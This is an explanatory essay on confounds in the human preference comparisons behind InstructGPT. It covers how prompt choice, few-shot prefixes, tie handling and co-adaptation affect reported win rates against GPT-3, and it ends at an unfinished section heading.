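# Measurement confounds in human preference comparisons of instruction-tuned and base language models

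## What was compared in 2022, and what a win rate measures

A human preference comparison evaluates language models on tasks that have no answer key. People read what two or more models produced for the same prompt and mark the output they think is better. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The method suits drafting, brainstorming and conversation, where two good answers may have few words in common. It can also measure the gain from extra training by comparing a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of text (a word or a piece of one), with an instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to carry out requests.

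On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that labelers, the people it paid to write and judge outputs, preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the base model GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The tuned model was part of the InstructGPT family. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the full account in March.

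Such a result depends on the two models, but also on which prompts the researchers choose, how they present them to a model not trained to follow requests, where they cut off the outputs, and how they hire and instruct the judges. A confound is a difference in these conditions or in the outputs that shifts the result but is not the quality the result is supposed to measure.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

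GPT-3 continues the text it is given, such as the opening of a news report. If that text is a request, GPT-3 may produce an answer or more requests, because either can follow a request on a web page.

Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with example answers written by labelers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any output a single score. Training minimizes −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the output the labeler preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As they explain, the difference between two scores then represents the log-odds that a labeler will prefer one output to the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning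 from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model produced outputs for about 31,000 customer prompts, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model towards outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the original SFT model. The models usually called InstructGPT also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text during this stage, to limit declines in performance on other tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues report that tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for the 175B supervised model and 60 for the 175B InstructGPT, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. OpenAI wrote that tuning can be thought of as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since using under 2% of the original computation and data leaves limited room to teach new ones.

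The training target is also very similar to what the test measures. RLHF trains a model to produce text that it predicts labelers will prefer, and the win rate is how often labelers choose that model's text in a comparison. A high win rate is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show which features of the text the labelers were responding to.

### The evaluation and its headline numbers

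Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, and compared each with GPT-3 and with the supervised models at the same three sizes. They also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a set of worked examples placed before the prompt to steer a base model into answering. The appendices of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* report 3,196 prompts in the main test set. All of them came from customers whose prompts the researchers had kept out of training.

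A team of about 40 contractors did the main judging. They gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or made up facts. They also ranked the outputs for each prompt, with ties allowed. For every model, the researchers computed how often labelers preferred its outputs to those of one fixed opponent, the 175B supervised model, which they chose because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". This was a sensible choice because every model would beat a very weak opponent nearly every time, and the chart would not separate them.

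Labelers ranked GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, the supervised fine-tuned models, and the RLHF models. Ouyang and colleagues also report direct comparisons between the 175B models. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71 ± 4%. They also preferred it to versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, in 78 ± 4% and 79 ± 4% of comparisons respectively.

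### Log-odds

Preference gaps are hard to compare in percentages, because the scale is compressed near 0% and 100%. Raising a win rate from 85% to 95% takes a much larger improvement than raising it from 50% to 60%, since losses must fall from 15 in a hundred to 5. The log-odds of a win rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), corrects for this compression. An even contest has log-odds of 0. A win rate of 71% has odds of 2.4 to 1 and log-odds of 0.90, and a win rate of 85% has odds of 5.7 to 1 and log-odds of 1.73.

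| 175B InstructGPT against | Win rate | Log-odds | Independent comparisons that would give this margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 | about 540 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 | about 490 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 1.27 | about 410 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 1.32 | about 400 |

The prefix looks more important in log-odds than in percentages. It lowers InstructGPT's win rate by 14 percentage points, but it lowers the log-odds by 0.84 from 1.73, which is nearly half the gap.

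Subtracting log-odds in this way assumes that each model has a single strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of paired contests, each contestant has one strength s, and the log-odds that A beats B are s_A − s_B. The gap from A to C therefore equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The reward model has the same form for individual outputs. The assumption can fail for whole models, averaged over thousands of unlike prompts, because one model may be strong on stories and another on questions. A can then beat B on average, and B beat C, while A's margin over C is smaller than the sum of those two margins, or in an extreme case negative.

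### How the 1.3B claim is supported

In their most famous finding, Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prefix. They give no head-to-head percentage for either pairing. They instead chart each model's win rate against the 175B supervised model, and the 1.3B InstructGPT's is higher than GPT-3's. The 85% figure comes from a comparison of two models of equal size, so it cannot be used for either pairing.

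Other figures in the paper allow a rough test of how well win rates against a common opponent predict the result of a direct comparison. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% against "our baseline", apparently the 175B supervised model, while the T0 version of GPT-3 won 26.8 ± 2% and the FLAN version 29.8 ± 2%. In log-odds these are 1.02, −1.00 and −0.86. Subtracting them gives predicted win rates for InstructGPT of 88% against the T0 version and 87% against the FLAN version. In direct comparisons, it won 79% and 78% of the time. The predictions identified both winners correctly but overstated both win rates by about nine points, more than the error bars can explain. The test is only rough because the paper describes the FLAN and T0 versions as "slightly worse" than the baseline, which fits poorly with win rates under 30%, and because the introduction to the conference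 version omits the three figures.

The chart is therefore fair evidence that people preferred the 1.3B model's outputs to GPT-3's. The size of that lead has not been published as a number, and an estimate read from the chart could easily be too large.

### What the error bars cover

The error bars in the paper are 95% confidence intervals. For n independent comparisons with win rate p, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on each side. Setting this equal to 0.03 at p = 0.85 gives n = 0.1275 × (1.96/0.03)², or roughly 540. Since ±3 percentage points is a rounded figure, any n from about 400 to 780 would be consistent with it.

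The figure of 540 is well below the 3,196 prompts in the test set. Either the direct comparisons used only part of the test set, or the researchers widened the intervals because the comparisons were not fully independent. There is reason to expect some dependence, because the test set averages 1.81 prompts per customer (about 1,770 customers), and one customer's prompts tend to resemble each other. Rankings also create dependence. Ouyang and colleagues found that, in the training data, comparisons from a single ranking task were so correlated that treating them as separate examples made the reward model overfit. The figure of 540 is therefore best read as the number of independent comparisons that would be as informative as the actual ones.

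Even at the low end of that range, chance cannot account for 85%. But this kind of interval covers only sampling error, the variation due to which prompts and judgments happened to enter the sample. Suppose some feature of the test conditions adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the tuned model's favor on every prompt. The tuned model would then win 62% of comparisons against an equally good model, and a true win rate of 77% would appear as 85%. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would shrink the interval from ± 3 to ± 0.3 but would not change the 0.5 bias.

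### What counts as a win

The treatment of ties alone can change the win rate. In 100 comparisons with 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 60% if only outright wins count, 70% if a tie counts as half a win, and 75% if ties are excluded. Ouyang and colleagues say they dropped ties when training the reward model, but don't say how they counted them in the published win rates.

A win rate also ignores the size of each preference. A slightly better output counts as much as a far better one, so a model could win 85% of comparisons narrowly and lose the other 15% by a wide margin. The scores from 1 to 7 partly fill this gap, but *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that preferences inferred from ratings disagree with those taken from rankings 60% of the time, and that the choice of method can change which model wins. The 2022 researchers collected both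 ratings and rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues report that the average ratings "largely track" the preference results. This supports the order of the models more than the exact percentages, because averages can match even when many individual judgments conflict.

### Three claims that one win rate may serve

Whether a difference is a confound depends on what people use the win rate to prove, and they use the same 85% figure for at least three purposes.

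The delivery claim is that, on this traffic, people prefer one system to another as each is delivered. This is the claim a company needs when deciding what to offer. OpenAI announced the result together with its decision to make InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which customers' software calls its models.

Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that the 1.3B InstructGPT is more capable than the 175B GPT-3, and their benchmark results would contradict that claim. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the 1.3B model scored 55% without worked examples and the 175B model scored 78%. On DROP, which tests simple reasoning over the facts in a paragraph, the 1.3B model scored 24 with worked examples and the 175B model scored 35.

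The tuning claim is about how much the extra training increased helpfulness, apart from any change in presentation such as length, layout or tone. Ouyang and colleagues come close to making this claim when they write that RLHF makes models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase", and infer that work on alignment is currently more cost-effective than training larger models. The March version limits this inference with the phrase "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution", but the conference version omits the limit.

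A single flaw can invalidate the capability claim without affecting the delivery claim. One of the paper's sample prompts asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. The 175B GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while the 175B InstructGPT started on the story. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 can perform such tasks but needs more careful prompting. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if GPT-3 went wrong like this on 70% of prompts and lost all of them, and the two models were equally good on the remaining 30% and split the wins, InstructGPT's win rate would be 70% + 15% = 85%.

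The 85% win rate is sound as a claim about what users receive, since a customer who sends those prompts unchanged does get three assignments from GPT-3 and nothing about a frog. It is worthless as a claim about capability, because the two models were level wherever both attempted the task, and the other 70% of prompts give no information about what GPT-3 would have written had it attempted them. More data of the same kind would not help. Measuring capability requires a different test that gives the base model a prompt it can use.

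If tuned outputs are longer and labelers like length, part of the estimated gain in helpfulness comes from the longer format rather than better content, which weakens the tuning claim. The delivery claim may be unaffected, provided that customers like length too.

The delivery claim needs the least evidence of the three, but it still needs some. The labelers were not the customers who had written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of a prompt may differ from what its author wanted. The models in the paper also differed slightly from the ones on sale, which OpenAI describes in a footnote as updated versions trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method. And "as delivered" has no single meaning for a base model, because its users usually write prompts that help it do the task. The relevant figure is 85% for a customer who types a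 bare request, and closer to 71% for one who already has a good few-shot prefix.

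## Choosing the test prompts

Ouyang and colleagues took most of the prompts for their main test from customers who were trying earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for using OpenAI's models by hand. People tend to type plain requests to an instruction-tuned model, and GPT-3 handles plain requests worse than any other input. The 85% win rate therefore depends partly on whose prompts the researchers collected.

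### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues explain that customers rarely sent instruction-like prompts to the regular GPT-3 models, so GPT-3 traffic could not have supplied the same data. The researchers began by asking labelers to write prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were an instruction followed by several worked examples, and some followed use cases that customers had described when applying for API access. The researchers trained the first InstructGPT on example answers, without RLHF, and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers then typed instructions to it, and OpenAI alerted them that it could use those prompts to train later versions. These customer prompts became the main source for both training and testing.

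| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| RLHF | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |
| Main test | 0 | 3,196 | 100% |

The training prompts became more like the test prompts with each stage. The first row overstates the variety of the labelers' prompts, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by adding different sets of worked examples.

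Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept no more than about 200 from any one customer. They also left out production traffic, the prompts that customers' finished products send, because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground. These choices are reasonable, but they mean the main test covers a varied collection of requests that people typed by hand and gives little weight to how often a prompt is sent, even though a finished product may send one carefully tested template thousands of times a day. Production traffic would probably have contained more prompts already tuned to a particular model.

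### What the customers asked for

Labelers sorted the reward model's customer prompts by use. Generation, such as writing stories, advertisements or emails, made up 45.6%. Open question answering, where the model must answer from general knowledge, made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarization 4.2%. Classification and all other uses made up 3.5% each. Closed question answering, where the prompt supplies a text containing the answer, made up 2.6%, and extracting items from a text 1.9%.

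These categories describe the task but not how the customer worded it. Someone who wants a story about a wise frog can ask for one (an instruction prompt) or write the first line and let the model continue (a continuation prompt). Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers marked 15.5% of the reward model's training prompts and 16.2% of its validation prompts as continuations. They give no figure for the test set, but about 16% is a fair guess because the prompts came from the same source.

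Most of the test prompts were also short. Half had 49 tokens or fewer and a quarter had 17 or fewer, while the median in the supervised training data was 283. A base model has to infer from the text so far what sort of document it is continuing, and 17 tokens provide little evidence. A tuned model needs less context because it has already been trained to respond with an answer.

### What holding out customers achieves

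Keeping the test customers' prompts out of the training data was a sound precaution. Customers reuse templates, so InstructGPT could otherwise have scored well by training on near-copies of the test prompts. The win rate is therefore a fair estimate for new customers of the same kind.

Assigning different customers to the training and test sets does not make the test neutral between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Customers in both groups used the same interface and the same early InstructGPT models, so they had learned to word their requests in similar ways. Even though the test prompts were new to InstructGPT, it had an advantage because RLHF had trained it on similar prompts, while GPT-3 had no such training.

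### How prompts come to fit a model

People rewrite a prompt when it fails and keep it when it works. Suppose a customer types "Suggest some names for a baby boy." GPT-3 may continue with more requests like it. The customer then tries a heading and a numbered list with two sample names and a blank third item, and GPT-3 fills in the list. An early InstructGPT model gives names at the first attempt, so its users have no reason to write the second version. Over time, the records of the two models come to contain different wordings of the same request. OpenAI then trained new models on the InstructGPT records, so the new models adapted to users who had themselves adapted to an earlier model. This two-way process is called co-adaptation.

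Customers' tasks can change along with the wording of their prompts. A customer whose task went badly on an early InstructGPT had reason to return to GPT-3 or give up, and either choice would leave fewer such tasks in the InstructGPT records. We don't know how often this happened.

The resulting bias should mainly affect comparisons between InstructGPT and models that were not part of this cycle, such as GPT-3. Customers had fitted their prompts to early versions trained only on example answers, so the prompts suited the supervised models in the 2022 comparison at least as well as the RLHF models. The choice of prompts is therefore less likely to explain InstructGPT's lead over the supervised baseline.

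Records of real use cannot show how much wording depends on the model, because different people with different aims wrote the prompts for each one. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes a pre-registered experiment that gave everyone the same aim. Each of 2,059 people used an image generator to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. They had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image scored in the top fifth. The generators differed in capability, so the researchers could study whether people prompt a better model differently and how much of its advantage depends on their doing so. The researchers describe adaptation as a "complement", an economist's term for something that becomes more valuable when something else improves.

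By default, the DALL-E 3 service used in the experiment passes a user's prompt to the language model GPT-4, which may rewrite it before the service generates an image. Participants did not know this. Products built on text models can also do some of the adapting for the user, which is no problem for a delivery claim but undermines a capability claim. An image task with a visible target also differs considerably from open-ended writing, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect for GPT-3.

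### The test on GPT-3's own prompts

In the March version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that their prompts were designed for InstructGPT models and so probably put the GPT-3 baselines at a disadvantage. They therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Their appendix gives invented but realistic examples of both kinds of prompt.

| Task | Prompt in the InstructGPT style | Prompt in the GPT-3 style |
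|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" | "Baby name ideas for a boy:", then "1. Alfred", "2. Theo" and a bare "3." |
| Simplifying a text | "Summarize this for a second-grade student:", then the text | A parent's remark that a second grader asked about a passage, the passage, then "I rephrased it for him" in simple terms and an opening quotation mark |
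| Rewriting | "Rewrite the following text to be more light-hearted:", then the text | "Rephrase this for me:", a sentence, then "Alternate phrasing:" and an opening quotation mark |
| Fiction | A request for a short story about a bear that befriends a seal | A few lines of a scene that break off at "He hadn't even begun to" |

In the GPT-3 style, the customer writes a document in which the wanted text is the most likely to come next. The parent's remark in the second row is fiction, written only to make a simple paraphrase the natural continuation. But the two styles overlap. The GPT-3 examples include a plain request, "Name some rare gems", and the InstructGPT examples include an article followed by "Tl;dr:", a classic continuation cue. Both lists also contain the same opening for a chat with a helpful assistant.

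Ouyang and colleagues found that their results "do not change significantly" on prompts written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is the best evidence in the paper against the objection that the prompts decided the outcome. If InstructGPT had won only because GPT-3 could not interpret bare requests, its lead should have mostly disappeared on these prompts.

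InstructGPT was better prepared for the second test than GPT-3 was for the first. InstructGPT had trained on some continuation prompts and some prompts with worked examples, so it could handle the GPT-3 style too, while GPT-3 had no matching preparation for bare requests. This difference counts partly in InstructGPT's favor, because a model that does well on both styles is more useful to customers than a model that needs one of them.

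The result is better evidence for the order of the models than for the size of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues do not state the second test's win rates in the text, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant. If two independent win rates each have a margin of ±4 percentage points, the margin on their difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so a fall from 85% to 80% would not be significant. The slight decline at larger sizes is in the direction expected from a mismatch between prompts and models, but it is too small and too loosely described to show that a mismatch caused it.

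The prompts customers sent to GPT-3 are also not the best prompts for it, because they include failed first attempts as well as the versions customers settled on. One example in the appendix is the line "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times, and it is hard to see what a good output would be. The second test measures how well GPT-3 did with the prompts its customers sent. It doesn't measure how well GPT-3 could do with prompts that an expert had written for each task.

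A few-shot prefix might have helped GPT-3 on some of these prompts. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that labelers significantly preferred InstructGPT on both sets of prompts, even when the researchers added a prefix to GPT-3's prompts. OpenAI gave no separate win rate for the prefix on the second set. The prefix probably helped less there, since many of those customers had already included cues or worked examples.

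The main text of the conference version omits both the admission about the prompts, which is the strongest reason to doubt the main comparison, and the sentence that reports the second result, which is Ouyang and colleagues' answer to that doubt. They describe the data in that text as prompts submitted to "a commercial language model API", without adding that most of the customers were using InstructGPT at the time.

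### The comparison with FLAN and T0

The versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0 help separate two explanations for InstructGPT's lead. One is that any training on instructions is enough to beat a base model. The other is that the training has to resemble the test prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues gave the FLAN and T0 models a fair test. They trained each on roughly a million examples, compared several training runs, and used their own reward model to pick the best version of each, which should have favored versions the labelers would like. Both models did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with a good prefix, and worse than the supervised baseline. That baseline was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts, while the chosen FLAN and T0 versions were each trained on 896,000 examples.

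Instruction training in general therefore cannot explain all of InstructGPT's lead. The comparison with the supervised baseline is especially informative because neither model used RLHF. The two differed in their training data, and the model trained on about seventy times as many examples still did worse because those examples were the wrong kind.

The InstructGPT paper gives two reasons why people preferred its model to the FLAN and T0 models. First, public datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, mainly classification and question answering. These make up only about 18% of the customer prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make public datasets as varied as what real users type. Both reasons are plausible, but they also imply that the ranking depends on the mix of prompts. A test made up mostly of classification and short factual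 questions would have been closer to what the FLAN and T0 models were trained on, and InstructGPT's win rates of 78% and 79% might have been much lower.

The data differed in subject matter. Labelers also wrote the example answers for the supervised baseline, and the main judges came from the same team. Some of the baseline's advantage may therefore come from matching the labelers' taste rather than the customers' prompts. The comparison cannot separate these two effects.

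### Preferences on sentence openings

Another result in the paper comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a public data set of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will produce offensive text. One opening reads, "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so". The model has to continue each opening, which is the task base models are trained to do.

Ouyang and colleagues ran 175B versions of GPT-3, the supervised model and InstructGPT on these openings, with and without an instruction to be respectful. Labelers then rated and ranked the outputs for 1,729 prompts. The paper's text gives no exact win rates against GPT-3, but the scale on its chart has no mark above 60%, so InstructGPT fell well short of the 85% it reached on customer prompts.

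Labelers ranked the supervised model last of the three. It produced the least toxic text, but its outputs fitted the openings least well. The researchers suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate continuations. On the customer prompts, labelers had ranked the same kind of model above GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prefix, so the order of the two models differed between the two sets of prompts.

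The two tests differed in more than the type of prompt. Labelers judged these outputs by how well they continued the sentence in a "respectful, plausible, and non-toxic manner", and were told to prioritize low toxicity when all the outputs were plausible. The researchers also chose openings evenly across the range of toxicity, so the sample contained far more offensive material than ordinary traffic would. Either difference could have altered the win rates. The result is good evidence that a preference gap measured on customer prompts need not carry over to another task, but we can't tell from it how much of the drop came from using continuations.

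### How the mix sets the win rate

An overall win rate is an average over kinds of prompt. If a share c of the prompts are continuations, and the tuned model wins a fraction w_I of comparisons on instruction prompts and w_C on continuations, its overall win rate is

W = (1 − c) × w_I + c × w_C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tuned model wins 85% of the time on instruction prompts and 55% on continuations. If 16% of the prompts are continuations, as in the reward model's data, its overall win rate is 0.84 × 85% + 0.16 × 55%, or about 80%. If 70% are continuations, the win rate with the same models and judges is 0.30 × 85% + 0.70 × 55%, or 64%.

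In this example, the tuned model wins overall with any mix of prompts because it is ahead on both kinds. The base model could win overall only if it were better on one kind. If the tuned model won only 40% of comparisons on continuations, the base model would come out ahead once continuations made up more than about 78% of the test. The second test in the 2022 paper can therefore support the order of the models, since a lead on both sets of prompts holds for any mixture of the two. The size of the lead depends on the mixture, so it remains uncertain.

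Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing a win rate for each kind of prompt, which lets readers apply the mix that matches their own use. This requires enough prompts of each kind. The 85% figure carries about as much information as 540 independent comparisons, of which continuations, at 16%, would make up about 86. With 86 comparisons, a win rate of 55% has a margin of about ±10.5 points, so researchers could not tell which model was better at continuations. To find out, a test should include more continuations than real traffic contains, then weight the results back to the real mix for the overall figure.

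### Giving both models the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) address a more general form of this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task means training a model on material that resembles a test but does not include the test items. It breaks no rule and can make a model more useful, but it confounds comparisons with models that had less of this training. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before testing.

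Strictly applying the remedy to the 2022 comparison would eliminate the base model, because GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers to these prompts is no longer one. It would be very nearly the supervised baseline the researchers already had. InstructGPT's lead over what appears to be that baseline was 1.02 in log-odds, compared with 1.73 over GPT-3, so it kept a substantial advantage over a model with some of the same preparation. The preparation was still unequal, because only 11% of the supervised training prompts came from customers.

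Equal tuning is a good way to compare two training methods, or a small model with a large one. It suits the claim that tuning improves helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size does, since that claim is about where to spend money on training. It cannot show how useful a base model is without tuning, because it requires tuning the base model.

For that question, researchers can hold the task constant and let the prompt vary. They would give each person in a group the same task, such as explaining a passage to a seven-year-old, and the same amount of time to get a good result from one of the two models. Judges would then compare the outputs against the task description, without seeing the prompts. The two 2022 tests instead gave both models prompts that customers had written for one of them. The image experiment has the right structure, with a fixed target, a time limit and a reward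 for success. Such a test costs more than reusing customer records, and its result depends on how skilled the prompt writers are and how long they have to improve their prompts.

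## Prompting the base model

Adding the few-shot prefix to GPT-3's prompts cut InstructGPT's win rate over it from 85% to 71%. What this drop means depends on how good the prefix was and how much help a base model should get in a fair test.

### Why a bare request can fail

A base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany, as in a list of quiz questions (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to repeat a bare query, invent further questions, add background to the query, or answer it in a way people don't like.

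The same model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues print a sample in which the prompt asks what a list in a short program is for. The 175B GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, but they note that it answers this question about half the time.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, explain why the results vary so much. GPT-3 learned from the writing of a great many people, so its output reflects all the ways that anyone might continue a prompt, including ways the user did not intend. If d stands for a kind of document, this can be written as

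P(text | prompt) = Σ_d P(d | prompt) × P(text | d, prompt).

The probability a base model assigns to a continuation depends on how likely each kind of document is, given the prompt, and how likely the continuation is within that kind of document. A model may be very good at answering questions and still do badly on a bare question because it gives too much weight to quiz sheets.

A few-shot prefix mainly changes the first factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bare question is equally likely to come from a document that answers its questions and from one that only lists them, but a question followed by a good answer is ten times as likely to appear in the document with answers. One worked example then moves the odds in favor of that document from 1:1 to 10:1, and three move them to 1,000:1. With three examples, the chance of getting another question instead of an answer falls from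 50% to about 0.1%. Real examples are not independent of each other, so the true effect is smaller, but the calculation shows how three examples can transform the output without changing the model's parameters. Reynolds and McDonell call this "task location" because the examples mostly indicate which existing skills the model should use.

### The prefix competition

Ouyang and colleagues describe in a footnote how they made the prefix. Two of the authors each spent an hour working with GPT-3 to come up with their two best prefixes. The team chose the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts. They then put the same prefix in front of customers' prompts of every kind, from stories to classification.

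The procedure was careful in some ways. The authors knew GPT-3 well, and they chose the winner on prompts outside the test set. Two hours of prompt writing did about as well as fine-tuning GPT-3 on the FLAN or T0 data, which is a respectable result.

The effort put into prompting GPT-3 was still tiny compared with the work behind the tuned model, which used example answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. Even at one minute per ranking, which is implausibly fast for ordering four to nine outputs, the rankings alone would have taken about 550 hours. This difference doesn't undermine the claim that tuning improves helpfulness, because the labelers' work is part of the method being tested. It does weaken any claim about what GPT-3 can do, because testing that would require a serious attempt to get good outputs from it.

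Four candidates are also very few. If prefix quality were normally distributed, the best of four would average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. These figures overstate the difference somewhat, because each author had presumably discarded weaker attempts during the hour.

### How much of the gap the prefix removed

A margin of m on a win rate p becomes a margin of about m / (p(1 − p)) in log-odds, which gives the following figures.

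| 175B InstructGPT against | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the bare prompt | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 ± 0.24 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 ± 0.19 |
| Difference | 14 points | 0.84 ± 0.30 |

The prefix removed 0.84 of the 1.73 gap, or 48%. Carrying the error bars through the division gives a range of about 35% to 62%, so the estimate is only precise enough to say "roughly half."

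The calculation assumes that both comparisons used the same prompts, or at least the same mix of tasks. The paper does not state this. If the prompts were identical, the same InstructGPT outputs probably appeared in both comparisons, and the errors would partly cancel, narrowing the range. If the mixes differed, some of the 0.84 could come from the difference in prompts.

The calculation also assumes that log-odds add up across pairings. If they do, GPT-3 with the prefix should beat GPT-3 without it in 70% of direct comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues do not report that comparison. Adding log-odds overstated the winner's margin for the FLAN and T0 models, so the true figure may be below 70%.

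The estimated effect of the prefix also depends on the scale. In percentage points above an even split, the prefix removed 14 of the instruction-tuned model's 35-point lead, or 40%. This scale is natural if GPT-3 always loses when it misinterprets the request and wins half the time otherwise. Under that assumption, it misinterpreted 70% of prompts without the prefix and 42% of prompts with it.

Neither scale shows how much of the remaining gap a better prefix would have removed. The 0.90 is InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 with this prefix, and the lead might be smaller with a better one.

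### Was the baseline too weak?

One objection to the 71% figure is that no single prefix can suit every task, and that people already knew better ways to prompt GPT-3. The best evidence from the time comes from Reynolds and McDonell, who tested several prompts for translating French into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation. The scores below are for Curie, a version of GPT-3 that they take to have 13 billion parameters.

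| Prompt format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the original GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| The headings "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| A sentence announcing a flawless translation by a masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

A prompt with two headings and no examples produced better translations than one with ten examples in the original format. Adding one example to the headings made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 had carried over the example's meaning as well as its format, as if the example and the new sentence belonged to one story.

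This shows that GPT-3's results depended heavily on wording, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect was in 2022, because it covers one task, on smaller models, with an automatic score. The original GPT-3 paper reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any of these, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on OpenAI's service.

However, the examples in a general prefix can also leak into the output. A prefix that gets GPT-3 to follow instructions is a poor introduction to the test's continuation prompts, such as a story that breaks off mid-scene.

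Ouyang and colleagues seem to have recognized this limit. In their second test, on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, they left out the version with the prefix because those prompts were "already designed to perform well for GPT-3". The paper therefore has no results supporting OpenAI's statement that InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 with the prefix on these prompts.

### Was it too generous?

The opposite objection is that the 71% makes GPT-3 look better than it would in ordinary use, because ordinary users don't write a prefix at all. Two people who knew GPT-3 well found this prefix using a reward model that no customer had.

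This point about delivery holds only for people who use the model directly. A company that builds a product on GPT-3 can write a prefix once and have its software add it to every request, so its users benefit without seeing it. If the product does only one job, the company can write a prefix for that job, which should work better than a general one. The gap for those users might be well below 71%.

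The complaint that the baseline was too weak mainly concerns capability, but it also affects the tuning claim when the realistic alternative to tuning is more work on prompts. A manager choosing between hiring labelers and hiring a prompt writer needs to know what a good prompt writer can achieve, and two hours of work by two researchers provides little evidence of that.

This complaint applies most strongly to the 1.3B result, because Ouyang and colleagues give no figure for the small model's lead over GPT-3 with the prefix. If the lead was small, a better prefix could have put GPT-3 ahead. The complaint does not affect InstructGPT's lead over the supervised models, since none of these models needed a prefix.

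### How far prompting alone can go

#### An assistant prompt from 2021

Shortly before the InstructGPT paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested prompting as a way to turn base models into assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they used a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI. Two of the authors had written the prompt "in an ad hoc manner" before the team built any of its tests. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

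The prompt significantly improved results on the team's tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models given the prompt often avoided harmful behavior, even though none of the conversations in it showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The prompt tended to make small models worse at language and coding tasks, while large models did about as well with or without it.

The main measure was accuracy at choosing the better of several responses. The prompt changed which responses a model favored, but this accuracy isn't a win rate for text the model wrote itself, so we can't compare it with the 71%. The prompt was also too long for GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have significant limitations, because it may only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training data.

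#### Three examples in the style of ChatGPT

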